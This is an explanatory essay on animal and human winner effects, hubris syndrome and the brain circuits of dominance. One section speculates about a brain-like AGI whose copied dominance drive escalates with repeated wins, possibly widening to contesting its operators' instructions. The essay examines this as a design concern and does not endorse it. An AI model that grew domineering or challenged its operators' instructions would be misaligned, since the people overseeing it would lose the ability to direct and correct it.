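# Winner effects and hubris syndrome: does winning make dominance escalate?

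## The feedback loop and the question it raises

In the winner effect, winning one contest raises an individual's chance of winning the next. Losing lowers that chance, which is called the loser effect. Researchers have found both effects in insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, mostly in captivity. Hubris syndrome is a proposed but not officially recognized personality change in which people who hold power become reckless and contemptuous of advice. Popular accounts often combine the winner effect and hubris syndrome into one story, in which success leads to more dominance.

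In the proposed feedback loop, winning a fight leaves an animal more aggressive, more confident or readier to take risks. Some opponents that would have stood their ground then give way in its next fight, so it may win again, and the new win has the same effect. Any of these steps can fail. Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006), in *Modulation of aggressive behaviour by fighting experience*, reviewed the animal evidence and concluded that losing makes animals less willing to enter a contest, while winning makes them more willing to escalate one. They also noted that past experience matters less once a contest becomes physical, so boldness seems to help more in standoffs than in physical fights.

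Big animals win many fights because of their size, so a string of victories alone does not show a winner effect. To isolate the effect, experimenters control which animals win. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, researchers housed each male mosquitofish for 24 hours with either a smaller or a larger opponent, which largely determined who won. Researchers cannot control whether prime ministers win, so they cannot isolate the effect in them this way.

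Fights of this kind are about dominance, which is priority over others gained by force, threat or intimidation. Prestige is rank that others grant freely, typically to someone whose skill or knowledge they want to learn. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White drew this distinction. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* recounts their argument that prestige is unique to humans. In *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, Tracy and Witkower (2026) treat the two as largely independent routes to high rank, but note that this scheme has critics. A fish that drives off a rival has gained dominance, whereas an elected leader has usually gained some prestige and the legal powers of an office, so it is an open question how far findings about fish apply to leaders.

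### When a loop runs away

Feedback is positive when it reinforces a change and negative when it counteracts it. Contests over food can produce both. *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance*, by Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues, describes how winning brings food, which can improve body condition and so help the winner in later contests. But the paper also describes how hunger or poor condition can make animals more competitive. Food-deprived male fruit flies are more aggressive over food than fed ones, and male blue-black grassquits (a small songbird) in poor condition dominate rivals in better condition. A well-fed winner therefore has less reason to fight for the next meal.

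Even positive feedback need not run away. That depends on the loop gain, which is how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop. Suppose a win adds one unit of boldness, and each unit of boldness returns 0.4 of a unit by way of its effect on later contests. The next trip then returns 0.16, the one after that 0.064, and the total is

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 units.

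With a gain of 0.9, the total would level off at 10 units. With a gain of 1.1, each trip around the loop returns more than went in, so the total passes 18 units after ten trips, reaches 64 after twenty, and keeps growing until something limits it, such as injury or a stronger rival.

The animal data allow a rough estimate of the loop's gain. Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024) pooled experiments from across the animal kingdom and found that prior winners win about two-thirds of their later fights, while prior losers lose about two-thirds of theirs. If an animal would otherwise win half its fights, and only its latest result counts, a win raises its chance in the next contest to 67%, or 17 points above normal. Its chance in the contest after that is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, about 56%, and then about 52%. The advantage shrinks to a third of its size each time, so the gain is about 0.33. The assumption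 that only the latest result counts is crude, and the gain would be higher if wins accumulated and lower if their effects faded between contests. On these numbers, the loop would have to be more than three times as strong for the advantage to grow.

The loop's gain is the product of the effects at each link, so a strong first link does not guarantee a large gain. If a win has a large effect on some hormone (0.9), the hormone has a moderate effect on aggression (0.5), and aggression has a moderate effect on the next result (0.5), the gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.23.

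A loop that does grow may eventually saturate, levelling off at a ceiling even as the wins continue. One reason is that the chance of winning cannot exceed 100%. *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, which reports on 480 staged contests between fish, may offer an example. A recent win or loss changed the behavior of fish that had lost a month earlier more than that of fish that had won a month earlier. The earlier winners may already have been close to their ceiling. Alternatively, an old win may make a fish harder to discourage, which would be a different effect from saturation.

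Once the wins stop, dominance may return to a setpoint, as body temperature does after a fever. Or it may work like a ratchet, rising with each win and not coming down by itself. The effect of a single contest typically lasts minutes to hours, according to Dehnen and colleagues, which suggests a setpoint. But long runs of wins or losses can have more lasting effects. Dehnen and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon mollies, another small fish, in which continuous winning or losing early in life still affected the animals' ranks 20 weeks later.

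### Two literatures and an analogy

The animal research is the older of the two. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe first described dominance hierarchies in 1922, and since the 1940s zoologists have studied how the outcome of one fight affects the next. Most of what they know comes from the laboratory. Dehnen and colleagues single out a study of wild savannah baboons, which recorded over 15,000 interactions across 15 years, as important support from outside the laboratory, but they still regard the broader importance of winner and loser effects in wild groups as unclear.

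The idea of hubris syndrome comes from David Owen, who trained as a neurologist and served as British foreign secretary in the late 1970s. In 2002, he lectured to British neurologists on serious illness in heads of government. His website's *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* describes how his interest widened from physical illness and depression to what he perceived as a change of personality in people holding high office. He published an article on the idea in 2006 and a short book in 2007. In 2009, he and Jonathan Davidson proposed diagnostic criteria in the journal *Brain*.

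Owen studied political careers, partly through biographies. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, a lecture to New York psychiatrists, Owen (2010) tied the syndrome to holding power and said that it tends to fade as people lose power. That would make it a setpoint phenomenon. In the same lecture, however, he judged that Tony Blair seemed just as carried away three years after leaving office as he had been in it. The evidence on whether the syndrome fades is almost all anecdotal. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, argued for taking the diagnosis seriously but knew of no study that had systematically followed the syndrome's course.

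Other writers then linked the two ideas by analogy. John Coates, a Wall Street trader who retrained in neuroscience, wanted to explain how traders behave in market bubbles. Collins (2015), in *The winner effect in humans*, quotes him on finding "a model taken from animal behaviour". A CFA Institute review of Coates's book applies the model to humans, saying that victory raises testosterone, which gives the winner an edge in the next round, and that confidence eventually turns into recklessness. Ian Mann's review for Fin24 discusses Owen's hubris syndrome alongside Coates's traders. *From molecule to market* (Coates, Gurnell and Sarnyai, 2018), a survey of the hormone research, appeared as a chapter in a book about hubris in leaders.

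The neuroscientist Ian Robertson stretched the term "winner effect" furthest. *How power affects the brain* (Robertson, 2013) applies it to holding power in general, and opens with Fred Goodwin, who ran the Royal Bank of Scotland until its near-collapse. Much of Robertson's evidence comes from brief laboratory exercises. In one, people who had just recalled having power over someone tended to draw a letter E on their own forehead so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. This is a sign of egocentricity, but briefly recalling power is very different from running a bank for years. Robertson also reports that senior executives were more likely than business students to view people in terms of their usefulness. Executives differ from students in age and were already the sort of people who get promoted, so the comparison cannot show that power changed them.

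Owen made a similar extrapolation about the brain. He cited an experiment on 35 patients with Parkinson's disease, in which those who believed they had a 75% chance of receiving an active drug released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, even when they received a placebo. There was no such release at 25% or 50%. Owen suggested that powerful people's confident expectations might have a similar effect, but he presented this as speculation and called for studies of dopamine in decision makers.

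The analogy also has a more basic weakness, which is that holding power differs from winning a contest. A leader may stay in power for years without a serious challenge. An animal with a winner effect also does better in its next fight, while Owen's leaders make worse decisions. Their recklessness may well bring them down, in which case part of the loop is negative feedback. The loop therefore needs separate evidence that success changes people, that the change lasts, and that it makes the next success more likely.

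### The same loop in a machine

The question for AI concerns brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI built on the learning and motivation principles of the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of such systems, proposes using human social drives as a starting point for the reward function, the part of the code that determines what the system finds rewarding. He would keep versions of sympathy and the wish for approval, but leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. He also thinks AGIs probably should not have traits such as bloodlust and status-seeking.

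Suppose engineers went against that advice and copied all the drives, including dominance, and the resulting agent won every contest it entered. Would its dominance drive, its motivation to seek and win contests for rank, keep rising?

One reply is that machines have no such drive. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* makes the case that people conflate intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. That may be a good reason to doubt that a clever machine would start wanting rank by itself, but it does not help once engineers have built the drive in. They might also do so without meaning to. Byrnes links status-seeking to the same approval reward that he wants to keep for the sake of honesty and norm-following. In a related Alignment Forum discussion of social status, he rejects the idea that status as such could be an innate goal,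 because it is too abstract. On that view a taste for rank has to grow, through learning, out of simpler rewards, and there may be no single line of code to delete. (Status in his sense is mostly prestige. An agent that craved admiration would cause different trouble from one that liked to intimidate.)

An agent that never loses is also an extreme case of unequal power, and Byrnes has an imagined pessimist and optimist debate what that would do to human-like motives. The pessimist suspects that decency depends on some chance of getting caught, and cites the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes ends up thinking that some good motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

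"More domineering" can mean several things, and they need not rise together. The drive itself could strengthen, so that the agent gives up or risks more for the same gain in rank. The earlier calculation doesn't settle whether this would happen, because it followed the effect of a single win, and here the wins keep coming. If each win adds one unit to the drive and 0.4 of the accumulated level survives until the next contest, the level settles at 1.67 units, however long the run. If all of it survives, the level rises without limit. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the engineers also copied the fading of winner effects.

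Winning could instead widen the agent's range of targets, so that it wants rank no more than before but seeks it over more individuals or in new kinds of contest. Biologists generally think that winner effects apply whoever the next opponent is, which is already a modest widening. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* presents a simulation in which the effects arise because the animals generalize what they learned from old group-mates to strangers. But going from one rival to another of the same species is a short step, and it gives little evidence about whether an agent that wins at bargaining would start to contest its operators' instructions.

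Or the agent could come to think more highly of its own ability. *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* treats past contests as samples that inform an animal how it compares with others, and Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, base their explanation on such updating. In a simple version, an agent starts as if it had one win and one loss, and estimates its chance of winning as its share of wins. The estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one win, 3/4 after two and 11/12 after ten. Each further win raises it, but by less and less. The agent isn't deluded as long as its future opponents resemble its past ones, but the estimate may be wrong for a kind of opponent it has never met.

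Observers often cannot tell from behavior alone whether winning has strengthened an animal's drive or raised its opinion of itself. When the mosquitofish from the housing experiment had to swim down a narrow corridor to reach females, previous winners got there more often than losers, but only when a larger male was in the way. Winners had no such advantage when the corridor was empty or held a juvenile, so winning had not simply made them more active. The winners may have wanted the females more when they had to compete for them, or they may have thought the larger male less dangerous. With an artificial agent, engineers could at least try to inspect whether the value it places on winning has changed or only its estimate of its chances, provided that its design keeps the two separate.

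## How much one win or loss changes the next contest

Prior winners win about two-thirds of their later fights, but this could happen even if the first fight had no effect on either animal. Suppose three animals differ in strength and the stronger one always wins. Two of them, picked at random, fight, and the winner then meets the third. The winner loses only if the third is the strongest of all, which happens one time in three. So winners win two-thirds of their second fights, and by the same reasoning losers lose two-thirds of theirs.

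Experimenters run this risk whenever they let two animals fight and then test the winner, a design biologists call self-selection. They can avoid it by choosing at random which animals will win and then rigging the first fight. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, describe how one team did this with sticklebacks, small fish whose males defend territories. The team gave a male a win by putting a rival into his tank, or a loss by putting him into a rival's tank. Each male then met an inexperienced fish of his own size in a new tank. Of the males with a win, 65% won again, while every male with a loss lost again. Because the males were assigned at random, strong fish should have been about equally common in both groups.

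To tell whether winners or losers changed, researchers need to compare both with animals that have not fought. In *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, 270 mangrove killifish each had three wins, three losses or three sessions of handling without an opponent, and then met an inexperienced fish of the same size. Losses clearly lowered a fish's chance of winning. Wins made fish more aggressive, but any effect on their chance of winning was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.09).

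*Winner and loser effects* (Yan, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the source of the two-thirds figures, pooled 168 effect sizes from insects, arachnids, crustaceans, fish, reptiles and mammals. Yan and colleagues thought that self-selection might inflate the results, so they compared it with random assignment and found no statistically significant difference. That counts against the idea that the two-thirds comes only from strength, because under random assignment strength alone should leave both groups winning half their fights. But the comparison could have missed a modest bias, and Yan and colleagues still advise against self-selection.

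In *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters*, small crayfish that had won their first fight later beat larger, inexperienced rivals in 16 of 23 pairings. Large crayfish that had lost their first fight beat smaller rivals in only 1 of 16. Experience seems to have outweighed size. But the experiment didn't assign who won the first fights, so the small winners may have been unusually strong for their size.

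### What two-thirds does to a streak

The increase from one-half to two-thirds matters more over several fights than in one. If every fight is even, an animal that has just won has a (1/2)⁴ chance, or about 6%, of winning the next four. At two-thirds, the chance is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, and the animal wins an average of two more fights before it loses, instead of one.

| Assumption | 1st further win | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All four |
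|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fight is even | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Winner effect, only the latest result counts | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 20% |
| No winner effect, the stronger animal always wins | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 33% |

The winner effect in the second row makes this streak three times as likely, but without any escalation. Escalation would mean that the chance of winning, or the readiness to fight, keeps rising with each win. In this row, the animal is exactly as likely to win again after its fourth win as after its first. Its advantage faded in the earlier calculation of the loop's gain because that calculation followed all prior winners, including those that went on to lose, while this row follows only animals that keep winning.

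A rising win rate would not prove escalation either. It also rises in the third row, where the animals never change, because an animal with a longer streak is more likely to have been strong to begin with. To find out whether wins build on each other, researchers would have to give randomly chosen animals one, three or ten wins and compare them. The killifish experiment did not make this comparison, because it gave every winner three wins.

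### Which effect is stronger, and how long each lasts

Perkes and Laskowski point out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no general difference between the effects of winning and losing. Which has the larger effect varies by species. Biologists have long thought that losing has more effect, and the sticklebacks and killifish fit that view.

Perkes and Laskowski also offer a reason why the relative strength of win and loss effects might vary. Suppose an animal faces a rival, both of size 50, and a recent result has moved the animal's estimate of its own size by 25. After a loss, it thinks it is half as big as the rival (25/50). After a win, it thinks the rival is two-thirds as big as itself (50/75), which is a less lopsided match. If it bases its effort on these ratios, the loss changes its effort more, even though both results moved the estimate by the same amount. With other rules for choosing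 effort, they could make their simulated animals respond more strongly to wins.

In a few species, losing has the opposite of the expected effect. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* reports that male olive fruit flies fight harder and win more after a defeat. The researchers matched each loser against a fresh male. The losers were therefore self-selected, but this should have biased the results against the finding, because losers tend to be the weaker flies. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (Gee, Seese and colleagues, 2025) mentions in its survey of earlier work that one species of cichlid fish becomes more likely to win after a fight that nobody won. Some of what looks like an effect of winning may therefore be an effect of having fought at all.

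The effects also differ greatly in how long they last. The examples below come from the literature surveyed in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* and in *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa* (Young, Craven and colleagues, 2026), a study of Madagascar hissing cockroaches.

| Animal | Experience | How long the effect lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
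| Field cricket | Win | About 20 minutes | Young and colleagues |
| Pumpkinseed sunfish | Win | Under 1 hour | *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* |
| Stickleback | Win | Under 3 hours | *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* |
| Stickleback | Loss | Began to fade within 6 hours | *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* |
| Mangrove killifish | Win | Up to 48 hours | Young and colleagues |
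| Copperhead snake | Loss | Undetectable after 7 days | *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* |

Some effects last longer. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, the gap between winning and losing mosquitofish did not detectably shrink over a week. Pigs still behaved differently after a win or loss even if they had joined a new social group in the meantime, according to *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs*.

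Results can disagree even within one species. An earlier killifish study found that the effects of wins and losses had disappeared within four days, whereas the experiment with 270 fish found no significant fading over seven. Three wins or losses in a row may have a stronger effect than one, but experiments can also be too small to detect a weak effect. An experimenter needs about 70 fights for an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 67% rather than 50% at the usual threshold for significance, and nearly 800 if the win rate has fallen to 55%. In Perkes and Laskowski's simulations, winners still slightly overrated themselves after 100 further contests, but experiments of ordinary size would usually have missed this. An effect reported to last three hours may therefore have lasted longer but become too small for that experiment to detect.

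### Self-assessment and social cues

Biologists have two main explanations for how one result affects the next. The self-assessment hypothesis is that an animal rates its own ability higher after a win and fights harder, which is the updating described earlier. The social-cue hypothesis is that a winner gives off a signal, perhaps a posture or a scent, that makes rivals less willing to fight it.

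Perkes and Laskowski's model can be used to work out how much an animal's self-assessment would have to change. In the model, each animal brings a "wager" to the contest:

wager = 0.7 × size + 0.3 × effort

Size and effort run from 0 to 1, and effort equals the animal's own estimate of its chance of winning. The animal with the lower wager wins with probability

½ × (lower wager / higher wager)^6.3

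In this model, two animals of size 0.5 that both expect an even fight each wager 0.5, and each wins half the time. If an earlier win leads one of them to estimate its chance of winning at 61%, its wager rises to 0.533 and its actual chance of winning rises to about two-thirds. A gain of 11 percentage points in confidence is therefore enough to produce a typical winner effect. Perkes and Laskowski chose the weights and the exponent to resemble contests in which size usually decides the winner, so the 11 points are only illustrative.

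Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by seeing whose behavior changes first. If self-assessment is responsible, a winner should act more boldly even towards a rival that cannot see or smell it. If rivals are responding to a signal, they should give way before the winner acts differently, and stop giving way when an experimenter masks the signal. A second test is whether more surprising wins have a larger effect. In Perkes and Laskowski's model, beating a larger rival raises an animal's assessment of itself more than beating a smaller one. A scent that only marked recent winners would be the same after either win.

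Young and colleagues looked for signals in their cockroaches by recording each male's behavior in the minute before a fight. This behavior did not significantly predict who won, although behavior during the fight predicted it very well, and they concluded that the social-cue hypothesis had no support under their conditions. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because they had only 33 fights, against opponents 10% to 25% heavier, and recorded movements and sounds but not scents. Previous winners also did no better than the other males, so there was no winner effect for a signal to explain.

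In crickets, blocking the receptors for octopamine, a chemical messenger in the insect nervous system, eliminates the winner effect. So the effect requires a change inside the winner, though a rival might still respond to outward signs of that change.

People seem to respond to an opponent's record. Cosmos' *An opponent on the rise can mess with your head* describes an analysis of more than 117,000 professional tennis matches and five million observations from online amateur chess. Players did worse against evenly matched opponents they knew were climbing the rankings. Intimidation could explain this, but a climbing player may also be better than their current ranking suggests.

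### Experiments on people

*Winner and loser effects in humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) reports the first controlled experiments on whether winning helps people win again. In one, students played two rounds of the shooting game Overwatch against computer programs presented as two different students in another room. The first opponent was easy for half the players and hard for the other half, and the second was moderately difficult for everyone. A player's score was the number of times they eliminated the opponent minus the number of times the opponent eliminated them. In the first round, the assigned winners averaged +21 and the assigned losers −20. In the second, the assigned winners outscored the assigned losers by about 4 points, on a scale from −40 to +40.

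Smith and Dukas's final sample was 219 players. They left out six others whose first-round result was the opposite of the one assigned, including five who won when assigned to lose. Leaving out these five good players makes the losing group look slightly worse. If each would have scored 15 points above the group's average, their exclusion lowers that average by about 0.7 points.

In the second experiment, 166 people took a reading test online. Half first got easy passages and then heard they were in the top tenth of test takers. The rest got hard passages and heard they were in the bottom tenth. Everyone then read the same two moderately difficult passages and answered ten questions. The supposed high scorers did better, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.04), and the size of the effect depended on how much people usually read.

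Smith and Dukas print effect sizes of d = 0.25 for the game and d = 0.16 for the reading test, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Those values appear to be a different measure, Cohen's f, which is half as large when there are two equal groups. The test statistics in the paper imply a d of about 0.5 for the game and 0.33 for reading. With a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen winner would outscore a randomly chosen loser about 64% of the time. The comparable figure for animals would be about 80%. (A prior winner has odds of 2 to 1 against a fresh opponent, who has odds of 2 to 1 against a prior loser. If the odds multiply, the winner has odds of 4 to 1 against the loser.)

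The computer opponent could not be intimidated, so social cues cannot explain the result of the game, and the players themselves must have changed. There was no neutral group, so the winners may have improved, the losers may have got worse, or both. An easy opponent also gives a player different practice from a hard one. Neither experiment tested dominance itself, because a player who shoots or reads better after a success has not necessarily become more eager to outrank others.

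### Sports and online chess

Sports offer real stakes and far larger samples, but nobody assigns the winners at random. The economist Lionel Page studied tennis tie-breaks, the short deciding games that end a level set, because close ones come closest to a random result. In 2009 he reported that players who won a close first-set tie-break won about half a game more than their opponents in the second set. Page called this an effect of one game, the difference between finishing half a game ahead and half a game behind. In 2017 he and John Coates, the former trader, reported a similar pattern among closely ranked professional men. They did not find it among women, whereas Smith and Dukas found effects of similar size in both sexes.

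The obvious objection is that better players win tie-breaks. In *Tennis*, Gelman (2009) published an exchange about this between Page and a reader, Guy Molyneux. Page had assumed that longer tie-breaks mean more evenly matched players, but Molyneux calculated that length is almost no guide to this. At six points each, two players who both win 67% of their service points have a 55.8% chance of being level again two points later. If one wins 72% on serve and the other 62%, the chance is 55.3%, yet the better player will win 61% of such tie-breaks.

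Page replied that in tie-breaks of 20 points or more, winners and losers had practically the same seedings and betting odds, but the winners still did 0.6 games better in the next set. If tie-break winners were simply better players, those who won a close tie-break in the second set should also have done better in the first, but he found that they had not.

Molyneux called the backward test a strong argument but wanted to see more of the data behind it. He also noted that the winners of somewhat shorter tie-breaks, from 12 to 18 points, were consistently about two seeds better than the losers. The backward test accounts fairly well for lasting differences in skill, and for a bad night's sleep, which would affect both sets. It cannot rule out changes during the match, such as an injury, or one player working out the other's weaknesses, the explanation Molyneux favored. The winner also plays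 the next set against the same opponent, whereas a winner effect in animals normally means doing better against a new one.

Online chess avoids that last problem. Gee and colleagues used games from Lichess, a site that pairs people with opponents of similar rating and assigns colors at random. Their main analysis covered one-minute games, which players often play in quick succession. It included over 590,000 games from 36 players of moderate ability and over 220,000 from 25 grandmasters. For each player, they estimated how much the result of one game changed the chance of winning the next, after adjusting for color and the difference in ratings.

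On average, players were no more likely to win after a win than after a loss. Estimates for individual players ranged from 10 percentage points less likely to 12 points more likely, and most were indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same for the last ten games instead of one, and for three-minute games. The method could detect fairly small effects, since it found that playing White raises a grandmaster's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. But it combines the effects of winning and losing into one estimate, so it would miss a winner effect in players who improve just as much after a loss.

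This is roughly what the self-assessment hypothesis would predict. The players of moderate ability had played an average of over 16,000 one-minute games each. If such a player estimates their ability by their share of wins, as in the earlier example, one more win raises the estimate by about 0.003 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a beginner's first win. But professional tennis players are also experienced, so if the tie-break effect is real, it probably has another cause.

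Being slightly behind might instead motivate a team to play better. Jonah Berger and Devin Pope found that professional basketball teams narrowly behind at half-time were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to win than teams narrowly ahead. *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2020) tested the same idea in 185,268 matches of basketball, rugby, American football and Australian football. It estimated the jump in the chance of winning between teams just ahead and teams just behind at half-time, who should be about equally good.

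Klein Teeselink and colleagues found that being narrowly behind raised the chance of winning in professional men's basketball from the period Berger and Pope had studied, but not in matches from other years or in the other sports. Across all the matches, the estimated increase was 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the 127,517 matches that Berger and Pope had not analyzed, the estimate was 0.0, with a margin of error of 2.5 points either way. Klein Teeselink and colleagues think the original finding was most likely a fluke.

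The result counts against a winner effect just as much. If a narrow lead gave teams a lasting boost, those narrowly ahead at half-time would have won more often. The margin of error allows for an advantage of at most about 2.5 points, compared with a gap of about 33 points between prior winners and prior losers in the animal experiments. But a half-time lead is only a provisional success, which the other team can erase within seconds of the restart.

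## What repeated winning changes in the brain

A win that affects an animal's next fight hours or days later must have left a physical trace. Neuroscientists have looked for it mostly in the brains of male mice. Their main candidate is long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connection between two nerve cells after both have been active together. The reverse, a lasting weakening, is called long-term depression.

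If a connection stores the memory of victories, winning should strengthen it. Strengthening it artificially should make a mouse that has never won act like a winner, and weakening it should undo the effect of real wins. Researchers can make both changes with optogenetics. They use a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into chosen nerve cells, then control those cells with light from an implanted fiber.

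### Winning in a tube

In the tube test, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and the one that backs out loses. Cage-mates often settle into a stable ranking. Choi, Jeong and Koo (2024) report in *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* that this ranking closely matches the results of other contests, such as which mouse gets the dry platform in a cage with wet bedding.

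Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017) recorded nerve cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), a region near the front of the brain, while mice competed in the tube (*History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*). Some cells fired more when a mouse pushed or resisted a push. When the team quieted these cells with a drug, the mice pushed less and retreated more. When the team stimulated the region with light, low-ranking mice began winning within seconds and won about 90% of contests against cage-mates they normally lost to. The light did not affect their movement or anxiety, according to Neuroscience News' *A Neural Switch for Becoming Alpha Male*.

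The next day, the mice competed without the light. All those with more than six stimulated wins kept their new rank, while most of those with fewer than five returned to their old one. The new rank was therefore more likely to last after a longer run of wins, at least over a day.

The number of wins may not fully explain the promoted mouse's advantage. A mouse with seven stimulated wins has also had more stimulation than a mouse with three, and its cage-mates have lost to it more often, so part of the advantage may have come from a loser effect in its opponents.

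Zhou and colleagues also studied the connection that brings signals to the dmPFC from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reports that repeated winning produced a sustained increase in the response to these signals. Strengthening the connection with rapid pulses of light raised a mouse's rank, and weakening it with slow pulses lowered the mouse's rank. The pulses acted on only one mouse's brain, so earlier losses by its cage-mates cannot explain why it started to rise.

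The new rank carried over to a different contest. The team kept cage-mates on a floor at 0 °C for half an hour, then moved them to an equally cold cage with one small corner at 34 °C. Mice that had risen in the tube rankings spent more time in the warm corner than before, even without brain stimulation during the test. This is some evidence that winning widens the range of contests in which an animal asserts itself. But the rivals were the same cage-mates, and they may have learned to give way in the tube and then done the same in the corner.

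In Zhejiang University's *The Secret of “Winner-Effect” revealed by ZJU Scientists* (2017), Hailan Hu, who led the research, credits the mice's greater perseverance and motivation, not increased aggression. The promoted mice did not attack newcomers to their cage, and the team measured no change in testosterone. In Scientific American's *Pinpointing the Brain’s Motivation Switch*, Helmut Kessels, a neuroscientist outside the team, suggests instead that the mice learned to expect a win. Either stronger motivation or an expectation of winning could make a mouse push harder.

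A later experiment only partly reproduced the instant wins. In *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, stimulating the dmPFC clearly made mice push more, but low-ranking mice showed only a tendency to rise in rank. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* reports that stimulating cells in the substantia nigra, a region involved in movement and reward, also raises male mice in the tube rankings.

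The tube test also has a ceiling. The top mouse in a cage of four cannot rise any higher, so researchers cannot tell from its rank whether its drive is still growing.

### Five days of attacking

Researchers usually study whether winning makes mice more aggressive with the resident–intruder test, in which a male that lives alone meets a strange male in his own cage. Much of the research concerns the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), a small area at the base of the brain. Stimulating certain cells there can make a mouse attack even if it has no social experience, so neuroscientists had long thought attacks came from fixed wiring.

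Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) exposed 138 male mice to a smaller intruder on each of five days (*Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*). Most became more aggressive, but their aggression leveled off on the fourth and fifth days. It was still above its starting level three months later, in the longest follow-up. A closer analysis of 15 mice found that they still spent more time attacking on day 30 than on day 1, but no longer clearly started attacking sooner.

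About 23% of the males did not respond to the training. They never attacked and therefore never won, so they are not evidence that some animals can win repeatedly without becoming more aggressive.

In the mice that did respond, fighting strengthened a connection to the VMHvl from the back of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Stagkourakis and colleagues compared the currents through two kinds of receptor on the receiving cells, AMPA and NMDA. The ratio of AMPA to NMDA current typically rises when a connection undergoes long-term potentiation, and it was higher in trained fighters than in inexperienced mice or non-responders. In four living mice, the team also saw the connection strengthen immediately after a fight.

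The team then used light to strengthen the connection on three days, while the mice had no social contact. On the fourth day, these mice attacked an intruder sooner and for longer than control mice did, so strengthening the connection had made them more aggressive without any fighting.

In another experiment, with eight mice per group, the team strengthened or weakened the connection after each day's fight. By the third day, mice with the strengthened connection spent about 20% of each session attacking, compared with 11% for ordinary trained mice. By the fifth day, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Mice with the weakened connection were about as aggressive on the fifth day as on the first. These results fit the idea that potentiation stores the effect of winning, but weakening the input to a brain area involved in attack might also calm a mouse that had never won.

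The leveling off could mean that the mice had reached the limit of their aggression, or that the test was too easy to reveal any more. So on the sixth day, each mouse met a larger male in an unfamiliar arena. Ordinary trained mice attacked for only about 3% of the time, while those with the artificially strengthened connection attacked for about 13%. This extra aggression had not shown up against small intruders, so a plateau against weak opponents is poor evidence that the underlying drive has reached its limit. The ordinary trained mice attacked so little that five days of easy wins seem to have done little to embolden them against a stronger rival on neutral ground.

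### Why some mice never start

The mice in this study were almost genetically identical, so genes were unlikely to explain why some attacked and others, the non-responders, did not. Before any fighting, the non-responders had slightly less testosterone than the others. Testosterone rose over the first three days in the mice that fought and then leveled off, but it did not change in the non-responders.

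Stagkourakis and colleagues then implanted small pumps in 12 non-responders. All six mice that received testosterone became aggressive, and none of the six that received an inactive liquid did. The dose raised blood testosterone to more than twice the average for trained fighters. The experiment therefore shows that testosterone can trigger aggression, but not that the small natural difference in testosterone explains which mice attack.

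Testosterone also made the connection to the VMHvl easier to strengthen. In brain slices from non-responders, the team could produce potentiation, but it faded within 20 minutes. Slices from non-responders treated with testosterone showed stronger potentiation, although this comparison rests on nine cells from six mice. In living mice, both potentiation and aggression appeared after treatment. Stagkourakis and colleagues acknowledge that the hormone may have strengthened the connection directly, or may have made the mice fight, with the fighting then strengthening the connection.

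### A memory of victory or of conflict?

The residents in these experiments both attacked and won. No group attacked and lost, so the results cannot separate the effect of winning from the effect of practice at attacking.

Unpleasant experiences that involve no victory can have a similar effect. In *Traumatic Stress Induces Prolonged Aggression Increase through Synaptic Potentiation*, Nordman, Ma and Li (2020) gave mice electric shocks to the feet. For at least a week afterward, the mice were more aggressive and had stronger connections from another part of the amygdala, the medial amygdala, to the ventromedial hypothalamus. Attacking also strengthens connections from the medial amygdala. According to *Potentiation of Divergent Medial Amygdala Pathways*, one set of these connections controls how long attacks last and another controls how often they happen.

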